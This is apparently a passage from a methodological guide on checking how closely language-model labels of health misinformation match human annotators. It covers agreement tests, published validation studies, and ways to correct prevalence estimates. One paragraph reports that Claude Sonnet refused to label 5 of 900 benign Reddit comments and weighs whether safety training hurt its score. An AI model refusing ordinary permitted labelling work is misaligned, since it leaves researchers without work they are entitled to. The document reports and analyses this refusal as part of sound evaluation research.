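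Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets, and at least one of their six models passed on nine of them with some form of prompting. The models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old, but the results still show why a model's accuracy should be compared with agreement between human annotators. In a word-association task with 16 categories, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the majority label on only 39% of items but passed because pairs of annotators agreed on 33%. In a task comparing chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% and failed. However, each annotator in that task had labelled only about 82 items, and a model can fail because the sample is too small to show that it is good enough.

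When one expert's time is scarce, a team can use a version of the test that treats the expert's labels as correct and compares the model with less qualified annotators. For example, a team with one oncologist and three students could test whether the model's labels or a student's match the oncologist's better.

The test is easier for a model to pass when the human annotators are poor, so a team could help its model pass by recruiting careless people. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report the annotators' agreement and, if it is low, to use an allowance below 0.10.

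When misinformation is rare, a model can also pass without finding any of it. Suppose 5 of 100 random posts are misinformation, three annotators label every post correctly, and the model never flags anything. Each annotator does better than the model on 5 posts and ties with it on 95. The model is behind each annotator by 0.05, which is well within an allowance of 0.15, so it passes against all three. It would also pass with an allowance of 0.10.

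Something similar happened in the original experiments. Human raters had given 89% of AI-written summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral was the only model that also gave high scores to nearly everything, and its advantage probability on that question was 0.87, against about 0.45 for the others. But across the whole dataset, its scores barely correlated with the raters' (0.12). Calderon and colleagues propose weighting items to correct for uneven label frequencies. A team studying rare misinformation should either weight items this way or use an enriched sample, and should report sensitivity in both cases.

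### Testing without shared annotators

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label every post, but many projects divide the work, as Anik and colleagues did in their first labelling rounds. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for such projects. It needs at least three human labels per post, but the annotators can differ from post to post.

The test measures whether a panel of three agrees less after the model replaces one of its members. It uses a bootstrap, like the one for kappa's confidence interval. Each round draws a new set of posts from the sample and three human labels for each post, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for those labels. It then swaps one of the three labels on each post for the model's label and calculates alpha again. The model passes if

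(mixed alpha − human alpha) + 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

is above zero in at least about 95% of rounds. The second term is the allowance. It lets disagreement rise by up to a tenth, so the model gets less leeway on tasks where people agree well.

If the human alpha is 0.72, for example, the allowance is 0.1 × 0.28, or 0.028, and the mixed panel's alpha can fall no lower than about 0.69. Replacing one person with the model changes two of the panel's three pairs, so the model's agreement with people can be as low as about 0.68. In practice it must be somewhat higher to allow for chance.

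A model that never flags anything should fail this test, because alpha corrects for chance. If 5% of labels are "misinformation" and the human alpha is 0.70, adding this model would lower alpha to about 0.34.

Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated labels, where they knew which models were more accurate than the annotators. The test passed 88% of those models with 100 items and 98% with 200, and it passed fewer than 5% of the less accurate models. When this test and the original wrongly passed models at the same rate, this one correctly passed more. The simulations used four labels, and tasks with only two labels need more items, so a misinformation study should plan for more than 100.

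They then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets, with 300 items from each. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%), or 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. Results varied widely by task, from judging sentiment in restaurant reviews, where every model passed, to judging persuasiveness, where none did. None of the datasets was about health misinformation.

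One dataset, a set of small photographs, had independently known answers. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Passing the test means little when the human annotators hardly agree with each other. In the simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The test also cannot detect mistakes that the model shares with the annotators.

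### A gap in the running example

The classifier in the running example did better in the validation than its earlier test scores predict. Those scores were a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 84%, so if a third of the posts were misinformation, its labels should have matched people's on about 79% of posts. Anik and colleagues found 88% agreement.

If the test rates were exactly right, a random sample of 101 would produce 89 or more matches about one time in a hundred. But the test rates are estimates too. Anik and colleagues trained on equal numbers of misinformation and other posts, and if they did this by dropping surplus posts, the test set had only about 132 posts. Allowing for the uncertainty in rates estimated from so few posts, a gap this large would occur about one time in thirty, so chance is a possible but unlikely explanation.

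A different mix of labels cannot explain the gap on its own. Agreement is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by prevalence, so with these rates it could not exceed 84%, even in a sample with no misinformation. The validation posts would also have to be easier to label.

The test posts may have differed from the rest of the collection. If a third of the rest had also been misinformation, and the classifier had performed as it did in the test, it would have flagged about 34% of it. It flagged about 21% of the remaining posts, or 4% of the remaining posts and comments if it labelled both. In the test, it wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless posts, so an overall rate of 4% would mean that harmless items were much easier to recognise outside the test set.

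If the classifier labelled only posts, the rest of the collection could have contained less misinformation. If its error rates were the same as in the test, flagging 21% of posts implies that about 9% were misinformation. But a random sample from that collection would then give a kappa of about 0.33, not 0.73. So either the classifier did better on these posts than on the test posts, or something about the sample or the checking raised its score.

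The annotators also agreed with one another more in the validation, with kappas of 0.67 to 0.75, compared with 0.48 to 0.69 in the earlier rounds. Easier posts would raise agreement, and so would practice or seeing the model's label, which the paper does not rule out.

The validation may have been too generous, because later filtering of the dataset may have removed almost half of the classifier's additions, but this evidence is not conclusive. Having new annotators label the same 101 posts without seeing the model's labels would show how much blinding mattered. Until then, 79% is the more cautious estimate of how often the classifier agrees with people.

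### Reviewing mistakes and correct answers

Scores show how often a model is wrong, but the team has to read posts to find out why. Patterns among the mislabelled posts can mislead unless the team also reads posts that the model labelled correctly.

The missed posts alone can't show whether the model has a problem with humour. In the illustrative table of 101 posts, the model found 28 misinformation posts and missed 6. Suppose 4 of the 6 missed posts are jokes. If only 3 of the 28 it found are jokes, the model has a problem with humour, because it missed 4 of 7 jokes and 2 of 27 other misinformation posts. If 19 of the 28 are jokes, it missed 4 of 23 jokes and 2 of 11 other misinformation posts, which is about the same rate.

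A team with too many posts to read can review all the model's mistakes and a random sample of its correct answers, as when rechecking final labels. Reviewers should note each post's features, such as whether it is a joke, a question or a personal story, before looking at the model's label. Otherwise they may notice a joke more readily in a post they know the model got wrong.

Reading the model's correct answers also shows whether it was right for the wrong reason. A model might flag a post because it mentions ivermectin, when the false claim is about something else. It would then wrongly flag posts that mention ivermectin accurately. Jamie and colleagues made this easier to check by requiring the model to paraphrase the false claim and list the visible evidence for every result it flagged. They did not have people check the topics the model assigned, so their finding that 72% of flagged results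 concerned unproven or alternative treatments relies only on the model's labels.

Some mistakes come from the model's input. In the TikTok audit, the model was given only the third of five screenshots, so it could not detect a claim that appeared only earlier or later in the video, and a better prompt would not fix that. If the human annotators labelled the same single screenshot, the mistake won't appear in the score, because they will have missed the claim too.

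### When two models agree

Agreement between models can't replace validation against human labels, even though running a second model costs much less than hiring annotators. In the TikTok audit, Mini and Gemini agreed on 96% of a larger sample of 386 results, with a kappa of 0.87. Nano agreed with each of them 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. Nano matched the human labels best and found the most misinformation, even though it agreed least with the other models.

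Mini and Gemini probably agreed so often partly because they missed the same results. Of the 19 results that people had labelled as misinformation, Mini missed six and Gemini missed seven. Gemini also labelled one result as misinformation that people had not. If Gemini missed all six of the results that Mini missed, the two models agreed on 48 of the 50, or 96%, the same as their rate in the larger sample. If they had no misses in common, they would have agreed on only 36 of the 50.

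A majority vote among the three models would not help in that case. Nano missed only three misinformation results, so it found at least three of the six that both other models missed, but the other two would have outvoted it on each one.

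## How closely models have matched human checkers on health posts

Published results on health claims imply kappas of 0.16 to 0.93 between models and human checkers. Agreement differed widely between two 2025 studies of tobacco misinformation, although both tested OpenAI models and relied on guidance from bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and the CDC.

### Tobacco claims and tobacco tweets

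Elmitwalli, Mehegan and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a multi-agent AI pipeline for automated credibility assessment*, built a pipeline of three GPT-4.1 agents. One agent sorts a claim by type, another searches health authorities and medical databases for evidence, and the third scores the claim's credibility from 0 to 100. Evidence quality counts for 40% of the score and scientific consensus for 25%. The pipeline then converts the score into one of five levels, from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely" to be credible.

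Two experts with doctorates in public health and epidemiology scored the same 20 claims without seeing the pipeline's scores, and the kappa between them was 0.74. Their scores differed by more than 15 points on six claims, so a third expert set the final scores after a discussion. The pipeline matched the level of the experts' final assessment on 14 of the 20 claims. The paper reports a weighted kappa of 0.68, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.84.

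That interval is narrower than ordinary kappa would give for 20 claims. An ordinary kappa of 0.68 would have an interval of roughly 0.42 to 0.94, and it would take about 50 claims to reach the published width. Weighted kappa counts a near miss as partial agreement, which can narrow the interval. The paper lists both levels for every claim, so readers can recalculate the interval.

| Version of kappa | Value | Approximate 95% interval |
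|---|---|---|
| Published, weights not specified | 0.68 | 0.52 to 0.84 |
| Ordinary | 0.58 | 0.30 to 0.86 |
| Linear weights | 0.79 | 0.64 to 0.93 |
| Quadratic weights | 0.91 | 0.85 to 0.97 |

All six mismatches are one level apart. With linear weights, the interval is slightly narrower than the published one, so 20 claims can produce an interval that wide. However, none of the usual versions of kappa gives the published value of 0.68.

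Two other figures don't match the list of claims. Elmitwalli and colleagues report that the pipeline came within one level of the experts on 95% of claims, but in the list it did so on all of them. They also report that it scored claims 3.25 points too high on average, with a p-value of 0.03, but a paired t-test on the listed scores gives a p-value of about 0.16.

The list can also be scored with only two labels, counting both "unlikely" and "highly unlikely" as misinformation. On that basis, the experts found six cases and the pipeline found four of them, with no false positives. Agreement is 90% and kappa is 0.74. Sensitivity is 67%, but with only six cases its interval runs from 30% to 90%. The pipeline missed the claims that plain packaging has no effect on whether people start smoking and that smoking fell by 20% worldwide in a decade.

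These claims were probably easier to check than ordinary posts. Each was a single sentence, and the researchers favoured claims on which experts already agreed. They also took some from WHO and CDC publications, which the pipeline could search.

Han et al. (2025), in *Building an Analytical Framework for Tobacco-Related Information on Social Media*, sorted 842,754 real tweets into six topics and drew 100 at random from each. Three researchers reviewed all 600 and identified 58 as misinformation. ChatGPT 4.0 identified 21, and 8 of those were among the researchers' 58.

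ChatGPT's labels match the human labels on 537 of 600 tweets (89.5%), but kappa is only 0.16 and ChatGPT's sensitivity is 14%. Kappa would have been even lower, at 0.11, if half the tweets had been misinformation and ChatGPT had kept the same sensitivity and specificity, so the rarity of misinformation does not explain the low kappa. In a further sample of 8,427 tweets, ChatGPT flagged 557, and the researchers confirmed 121 of them (22%).

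Much of the misinformation was subtle. In 36 of the 58 tweets, the author exaggerated or misused a claim that was at least partly true, for example by arguing that vaping should help everyone quit smoking because it had helped the author. Han et al. suggest that ChatGPT responded to extreme wording and struggled with claims about relative safety.

The labelling rules also differed. The researchers counted claims that vaping is completely safe or best for everyone as misinformation, but not the claim that it is safer than smoking. ChatGPT wrote its own criteria, which included claims that vaping is "significantly safer" if the tweet did not acknowledge the risks. This could explain some of the 13 tweets that only ChatGPT flagged, but it does little to explain the 50 it missed. The researchers also appear to have given ChatGPT the tweets as a batch and asked it to pick out misinformation. ChatGPT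 can skip a post more easily that way than when it has to label each one.

### Replies to false claims

A model may also have to label how people respond to misinformation. For *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected 900 Reddit comments about three claims that PolitiFact's fact-checkers had rated false or mostly false. The one health claim was that Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach to cure COVID-19. Two annotators labelled each comment as "belief", "fact-check" or "other". They agreed on 83% of comments, with a kappa of 0.75.

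The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a smaller version of the model that Anik and colleagues used, and compared it with seven models that received no training examples. RoBERTa had a macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, of 0.62. The best of the other models, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.50.

The final labels included exactly 300 comments of each of the three types, so chance agreement is one third regardless of how often a model uses each label. If each model's accuracy was close to its F1, RoBERTa's kappa was about 0.43 and Haiku's about 0.25. The paper doesn't describe how the annotators settled their roughly 150 disagreements, but the equal totals suggest that one annotator's labels became the final ones. If so, the second annotator's kappa of 0.75 is comparable with the models' kappas, and both models agreed with the final labels much less than the second annotator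 did.

But the models and the annotators had different instructions. For the bleach claim, the annotators' definition of "belief" included anger or ridicule directed at Trump, and political humour. The prompt for the untrained models contained neither the false claim nor this definition. It offered only generic labels such as "spreads misinformation", which few people would apply to a joke about Trump and bleach. RoBERTa could learn the annotators' definition from the comments it was trained on.

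Lee and colleagues also tried more specific labels for each topic. With these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.65, 0.52 and 0.54 on the three topics, an average of 0.57, compared with 0.42 with the generic labels. This removes most of RoBERTa's lead. The study is good evidence that fine-tuning beats a prompt without the codebook, but not that it beats a prompt that includes it.

### Videos, single statements and local advice

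Jung, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *MYTHTRIAGE*, studied eight myths about opioid addiction on YouTube, such as the idea that medication for addiction merely replaces one drug with another. Six clinical researchers judged, for each myth, whether each of 310 videos supported it, opposed it or did neither. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.76, and the paper's first author settled their disagreements.

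To label many more videos cheaply, the researchers trained small models on GPT-4o's labels. The small models label the easy videos, and uncertain ones go to GPT-4o. The combined system's macro-F1 ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 across the myths, with a median of 0.81.

The experts could watch the videos, but the models had only the title, description, transcript and tags, so they would miss any claim that appeared only on screen. However, the sample may have made the system look better than it was. Jung and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels to choose the videos, taking equal numbers for each label. This gave them enough relevant videos, but the experts were less likely to see myths that GPT-4o had mistaken for irrelevant content.

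Models have agreed most closely with human checkers on short medical statements. For *Detection of Medical Misinformation in Hemangioma Patient Education*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 82 statements about hemangiomas (growths of blood vessels) from social media, medical websites, guidelines and journals. Two specialists independently labelled each statement as a rumour or as accurate, and a third settled disagreements.

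DeepSeek-R1 matched the final labels on 79 of the 82 statements, which gives a kappa of 0.93. No whole number of matches out of 82 gives ChatGPT-4o's published accuracy of 91.0%, but the closest counts, 74 and 75, would give a kappa just over 0.8. If most of the rumours came from social media and most of the accurate statements from guidelines, writing style may have helped the models tell them apart.

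Advice about services can be harder to check because the right answer may depend on where someone lives. Prazak, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Disability misinformation on Facebook*, collected 1,407 posts from 20 public groups about topics such as applying for a waiver under Medicaid, a US public health insurance programme. They compared GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and the commercial tool Originality.ai with human labels. The tools were generally good at recognising accurate posts but varied in how well they detected misinformation, a difference that a single accuracy figure would not show.

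### The validations side by side

The table lists these results alongside studies from earlier sections. Figures are kappas unless marked otherwise. A dagger marks a kappa calculated from published counts or rates, and a dash marks a detail missing from the main text.

| Study and topic | Model | Items | Who checked | People with each other | Model with final labels | Disputes settled by | Labels hidden from checkers |
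|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anik and colleagues, with validation figures as repeated by Song and colleagues: COVID-19, influenza and HIV, Reddit | RoBERTa-large | 101 (published as 100) | Three annotators | 0.67 to 0.75 | 0.73 | Discussion | Each other's |
| Pessianzadeh and colleagues: cancer, Reddit | GPT-4o | 390 | Two cancer-care experts | 0.85 | 0.78† | Oncologist | Each other's |
| Jamie and colleagues: breast cancer, TikTok | GPT-5.4-nano | 50 | — | — | 0.75 | — | — |
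| Yu and colleagues: patients' own stories, Chinese social media | GPT-4o-mini | 400 | Two research assistants in oncology nursing | 0.78 | 0.65 | Third researcher | Each other's and the model's |
| Elmitwalli and colleagues: tobacco claims | GPT-4.1 pipeline | 20 | Two tobacco researchers | 0.74 | 0.68 (0.79† with linear weights) | Third expert | Each other's and the model's |
| Han et al.: tobacco, Twitter | ChatGPT 4.0 | 600 | Three researchers | — | 0.16† | Discussion | — |
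| Lee and colleagues: replies to false claims, Reddit | RoBERTa; Claude Haiku 4.5 | 900 | Two annotators | 0.75 | F1 0.62; 0.50 | — | None: ChatGPT had suggested comments for each label |
| Jung and colleagues: opioid myths, YouTube | GPT-4o and small models | 310 | Six clinical researchers | Alpha 0.76 | F1 0.68 to 0.86 | First author | — |
| Wang and colleagues: hemangioma statements | DeepSeek-R1; ChatGPT-4o | 82 | Two specialists | — | 0.93†; about 0.8† | Third specialist | Each other's and the models' |

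The results in this table are not comparable enough to rank the models. Two rows report F1 averaged over three labels, which cannot be converted to kappa. The Chinese study was not about misinformation. The share of misinformation also varies widely between samples, from 10% in the tobacco tweets to 57% in the hemangioma statements.

### What goes with high or low agreement

Kappa was highest for short, explicit statements and lowest for tweets that often misled by exaggeration. This may be because implied claims are harder to label, but the two studies also used different models, prompts and labelling rules.

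An older experiment found no such pattern. *Evaluating the Influence of Role-Playing Prompts on ChatGPT's Misinformation Detection Accuracy* (2024) repeatedly tested GPT-3.5 on 36 tweets about COVID-19, 12 of which were misinformation. The model detected 68% of the misinformation on average when the prompt did not assign it a social identity. It did about equally well whether a tweet mentioned COVID-19 or only implied it. But leaving out the name of the disease is a much simpler kind of implication than overstating a real finding, and 12 tweets are too few to rule out a difference.

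Agreement also depends on the number of labels. On the 20 tobacco claims, the same answers give an ordinary kappa of 0.58 with five levels and 0.74 with two. Much of the disagreement involves middle categories. In the study of Reddit replies, about 78% of the annotators' disagreements involved "other". Kim, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Large Language Models' Varying Accuracy in Recognizing Risk-Promoting and Health-Supporting Sentiments*, tested GPT, Gemini and Llama on posts about the HPV vaccine and heated tobacco. The models generally recognised clear support or opposition but had difficulty with neutral messages.

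The effect of enriched samples is harder to isolate, because no study in the table reports results from both an enriched and a natural sample of the same posts. Several studies, including the cancer, opioid and Reddit reply studies, used a language model to choose what people would check. Lee and colleagues tested whether this had made their sample too easy. One model's average confidence was only slightly higher on the chosen comments (0.62) than on random ones (0.60), and at least six of the seven untrained models agreed on only a quarter of the chosen comments. In the cancer study, by contrast, the experts saw only posts on which four models agreed, so its kappa of 0.78 is weak evidence about borderline cases.

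The checkers' expertise does not explain the pattern in the table. Kappas between human checkers range from 0.67 to 0.85, and clinical researchers labelling opioid videos agreed with each other about as well as Anik and colleagues' annotators did. No study had experts and lay people label the same posts, so the table cannot show how a model's score would change with different checkers.

Showing people the model's answer can have a larger effect. In *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), a study of AI-assisted notes on health misinformation, annotators read a model's reasoning and marked it reliable or unreliable. The majority accepted 99 of 100 judgments. The researchers call this a sanity check because they expected high agreement. The annotators were approving answers they had already seen, so this figure can't be compared with agreement between independent labels.

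### Whether newer models do better on the same posts

*Self-Reported Health Outcomes in Metabolic Health YouTube Comments* is one of the few studies to run an older and a newer model on the same health posts. It compared GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with human labels. When labeling whether a comment reported a positive health outcome, GPT-4o matched the human label on 394 of 471 comments and GPT-4.1 on 410. The kappas were only 0.30 and 0.33, partly because about 90% of the comments were positive.

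GPT-4.1 made 3 mistakes in labeling whether commenters were describing their own experience, while GPT-4o made 9. Kappa rose from 0.66 with GPT-4o to 0.84 with GPT-4.1, a large change for a difference of six mistakes. The newer model, GPT-4.1, did better on both labels, but neither label concerns whether a claim is true.

A more capable model does not always score higher. In the TikTok audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro found fewer cases of misinformation than the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano. In the study of Reddit replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.42 with generic labels, while the smaller Haiku scored 0.50. With topic-specific labels, Sonnet averaged 0.57 and Haiku 0.48.

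Lee and colleagues attribute Sonnet's poor result with generic labels to safety training. But Sonnet refused only 5 of the 900 comments, and an older version of Sonnet labelled those. Sonnet improved greatly with better labels, which suggests that the wording of the task was a bigger problem than safety training.

Agreement with human experts can vary widely between models. *Evaluating the quality of medical content on YouTube using large language models* compared twenty models' ratings of video quality with experts' ratings of the same videos. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa, ranged from well below chance to 0.82. Stronger models have come out since all of these tests, so the scores are probably a poor guide to what the best models can do now. A team can test a current model by running it on its own labelled posts, with the full codebook in the prompt.

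### What results from the rest of healthcare can add

Many more validation studies cover other medical tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used language models to evaluate material such as clinical notes, diagnoses and answers to patients. In the ten studies whose Cohen's kappas they compared, kappa between the model and human experts ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78, which is close to several figures in the table above.

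The median is only a loose guide to labelling misinformation, because the models in the review mostly judged text written by other AI systems. That text is usually fluent and on topic, and the model judging it often has a scoring guide or a patient's record to compare it with. A Reddit comment may be a joke, a fragment of an argument or a story that nobody can check. The highest kappa in the review, 0.88, came from judging the quality of medical images, a very different task from checking a claim about vaccines.

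The ten studies are also a small share of the 134, and researchers may be more willing to publish a high kappa. The results depend heavily on what counts as agreement. In one reviewed study, a model agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

One result in the review is closer to misinformation labelling. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts in their original form, but only 0.24 on concepts the researchers had altered. Health misinformation often changes one detail of a true statement in the same way.

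## Deciding what the labels can be used for

The classifier in the running example has a kappa of 0.73 with the final labels. A team can't judge from that figure alone whether the labels are good enough, because the answer depends on how common misinformation is in the collection and which mistakes would do damage.

In the illustrative table of 101 posts, sensitivity is 82% and specificity is 91%. If the classifier keeps those rates in other collections, *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for its precision:

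precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all posts that the model flags correctly, and the denominator is the share that it flags at all.

| Prevalence | Share of posts flagged | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 90% | 0.73 |
| One third | 33% | 82% | 0.73 |
| 10% | 16% | 51% | 0.57 |
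| 2% | 10% | 16% | 0.24 |

No single kappa threshold suits both choosing posts for human review and deleting posts automatically. Labels with a kappa of only 0.24 could still save reviewers a lot of reading. If 200 of 10,000 posts are misinformation, the model would flag about 1,040 posts, including 165 of the 200. Reviewers would have to read about 8,200 random posts to find as many. But a kappa of 0.73 would not make it safe to delete flagged posts automatically, since nearly one flag in five is wrong when a third of posts are misinformation.

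### What each use requires

A team building a dataset of misinformation needs high precision. Suppose it wants 90% of the flagged posts to be misinformation, and the model has a sensitivity of 82%. The model can then wrongly flag at most about one in 22 of the posts that aren't misinformation if a third of the collection is misinformation, and about one in 540 if only 2% is.

Anik and colleagues added 831 posts to their dataset because their classifier flagged them as misinformation. If 10% of the posts it searched were misinformation, about 410 of the 831 would be false alarms at the rates above. The flagged posts are few enough for people to check, which would remove most of the false alarms but wouldn't recover the misinformation the classifier missed. If the missed posts were mostly jokes, the dataset would contain few jokes, and a system trained on it to reply to misinformation would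 have few examples of them to learn from.

When the labels are used to estimate how common misinformation is, individual mistakes matter less if they cancel out. In the table of 101 posts, the six missed posts and the six false alarms cancel out, but the same error rates would not do so at a different prevalence. If 2% of posts contained misinformation, those error rates would make it look five times as common as it is.

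*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views, not posts, that go to content breaking its rules. If one view in 1,000 is of such content, a model that wrongly flags one harmless view in 1,000 will produce about as many false detections as real ones. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts mainly to avoid false detections, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum.

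If a model flagged posts for moderators, it would miss about 35 posts of misinformation in the 10,000 above, which would stay up, and flag about 880 harmless ones. Moderators would need about 17 hours to read all the flagged posts, including the correctly flagged ones, at a minute each. If the platform removed flagged posts without review, hundreds of people would lose a legitimate post, perhaps one asking for help with a symptom.

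A platform can set a cut-off for removing posts based on how bad it considers each kind of mistake. If wrongly removing a post is four times as bad as leaving misinformation up, removal makes sense only when a post is more than 80% likely to be misinformation. A flag that is right 16% of the time falls far below that cut-off, though it may justify having a person check the post. Pinterest uses the labels in Dobi and colleagues' system only for measurement, never to act against a post or a user.

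### Correcting an estimate of prevalence

If a team knows the model's error rates, it can correct the flagged share. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Flagged posts are either misinformation that the model caught or harmless posts that it wrongly flagged:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

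Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the model flags 15% of a collection, the corrected estimate is (0.15 + 0.91 − 1) / (0.82 + 0.91 − 1), or about 8%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction, with a confidence interval, when language models grade answers.

The correction can give impossible results. A model with a specificity of 91% has a false alarm rate of 9%, so it should flag at least 9% of any collection, even one with no misinformation. If it flags only 6%, the formula gives a prevalence of −4%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the estimate is negative whenever the flagged share is below the false alarm rate.

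A slightly negative prevalence estimate may be due to chance, but a strongly negative one suggests that the error rates were measured on posts too different from those being labelled. In the cancer study, GPT-4o flagged 2.19% of the full collection, and correcting that figure with its error rates from the enriched sample would give a prevalence of −18%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, sets negative estimates to zero. That is reasonable if the estimate is negative by chance, but it would also hide an unsuitable sample.

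A plausible estimate can be just as wrong. Suppose the model flags 15% of posts, and its specificity is 91% in the validation sample but 98% in the collection. The corrected estimate is 8%, but the true prevalence is about 16%, and the error is easy to miss because the estimate isn't negative. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* states that the accuracy estimates must be unbiased for the application at hand. Dobi and colleagues meet this requirement by drawing their validation items with the same sampling method as the items they measure.

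Even a representative sample may be too small. The specificity of 91% comes from 67 posts, and its 95% interval runs from 82% to 96%. With 15% of posts flagged, those limits give prevalence estimates from below zero to 14%. Measuring specificity to within one percentage point would take about 3,100 harmless posts.

Comparisons between groups are riskier still. Suppose misinformation makes up 10% of one forum and 12% of another, and the model's sensitivity is 82% in the first but only 60% in the second. If the team corrects both forums with the first forum's error rates, it will estimate 10% and 8%, and wrongly conclude that the second forum has less misinformation.

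Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. Language models graded biology answers from two other models, and Fiedler corrected both sets of grades with shared error rates. One comparison then favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. The risk grows as the denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, gets smaller. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimate by about 1.4 points when the denominator is 0.73 and by 5 points when it is 0.2. A team comparing forums, years or topics should therefore measure the error rates separately in each.

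### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Two newer methods avoid using error rates measured elsewhere. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first, often shortened to PPI. To estimate prevalence, PPI starts with the share of unchecked posts that the model flags. It then corrects this figure by adding the share of checked posts that people labelled as misinformation and subtracting the share of checked posts that the model flagged.

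Suppose a collection has 10,000 posts, and people check a random 500. They label 41 (8.2%) as misinformation, while the model flags 76 (15.2%), including 34 of the 41. The model also flags 15.0% of the 9,500 unchecked posts. The prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimate of the misinformation rate is 15.0% + 8.2% − 15.2%, or 8.0%.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that such an estimate is unbiased even if the model's labels are biased. But *PPI++* (2023) notes that if the model is inaccurate, the interval can be wider than the one from human labels alone. PPI++ fixes this by giving the model's labels a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. In this example the best weight is about 0.4.

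| Method | Estimated prevalence | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share, uncorrected | 15.0% | 14.3% to 15.7% |
| The 500 human labels alone | 8.2% | 5.8% to 10.6% |
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates from the 500 | 7.9% | 4.3% to 11.6% |
| PPI | 8.0% | 5.2% to 10.8% |
| PPI with a weight of 0.4 | 8.1% | 6.1% to 10.1% |

The uncorrected share has the narrowest interval but is far from the true share. Only the weighted version of PPI improves on the human labels alone. Getting an equally narrow interval without the model would take about 715 human labels, so the 9,500 machine labels here narrow the interval as much as about 215 extra human labels would, and labels from a more accurate model would narrow it further.

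Design-based supervised learning (DSL) is meant for studies that go on to relate the labels to something else, such as whether misinformation is more common in posts by new users. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, describe how it works. A small statistical model first predicts the human label of every post from the machine label and other facts about the post. Unchecked posts keep that prediction. For each checked post, the method calculates

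corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of being checked

The human label is 1 for misinformation and 0 for anything else. Suppose a flagged post has a prediction of 0.45 and a 50% chance of being checked. If the post is checked, its corrected value is 1.55 when people call it misinformation and −0.45 when they don't. Both values fall outside the range 0 to 1, but on average corrected values equal the labels people would have given, so the researchers use them in place of labels in their analysis.

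The two methods have different sampling requirements. Basic PPI assumes that the checked and unchecked posts are random draws from the same population, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) explains. DSL lets a team check flagged posts more often than others, as long as every post had some chance of being selected and the team knows that chance. Neither method works with a sample that contains only flagged posts or that someone picked by hand. The team also has to leave out any posts it used to write its prompt.

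Both methods normally treat the human labels as correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends DSL to samples in which annotators label every post and an expert adjudicates some. In the paper's experiments, this extension reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the adjudicated labels alone. The expert must also review a random share of the posts on which the annotators agreed, so the method can't be used when only disputed posts are adjudicated, as is common.

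Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues compared PPI and DSL on four collections of text, including one about misinformation. On average, both methods came closer to the results from a fully expert-labelled collection than a small set of expert labels alone. DSL usually did best, but on the misinformation texts it did worse than both PPI and the expert labels alone, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels, so a team with a hundred checked posts should probably use neither.

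If the model can output a probability for each label, those probabilities are worth saving. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping them, instead of only the most likely label, can affect how precise the combined estimate is.

### Wrong conclusions from model-labelled text

Even accurate labels can produce false findings. Suppose 10% of the posts in each of two forums are misinformation, and a model labels 95% of posts correctly in both. If all its mistakes in one forum are false alarms and all its mistakes in the other are missed posts, it will flag 15% of the first and 5% of the second. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns of errors like these, which depend on the thing being studied.

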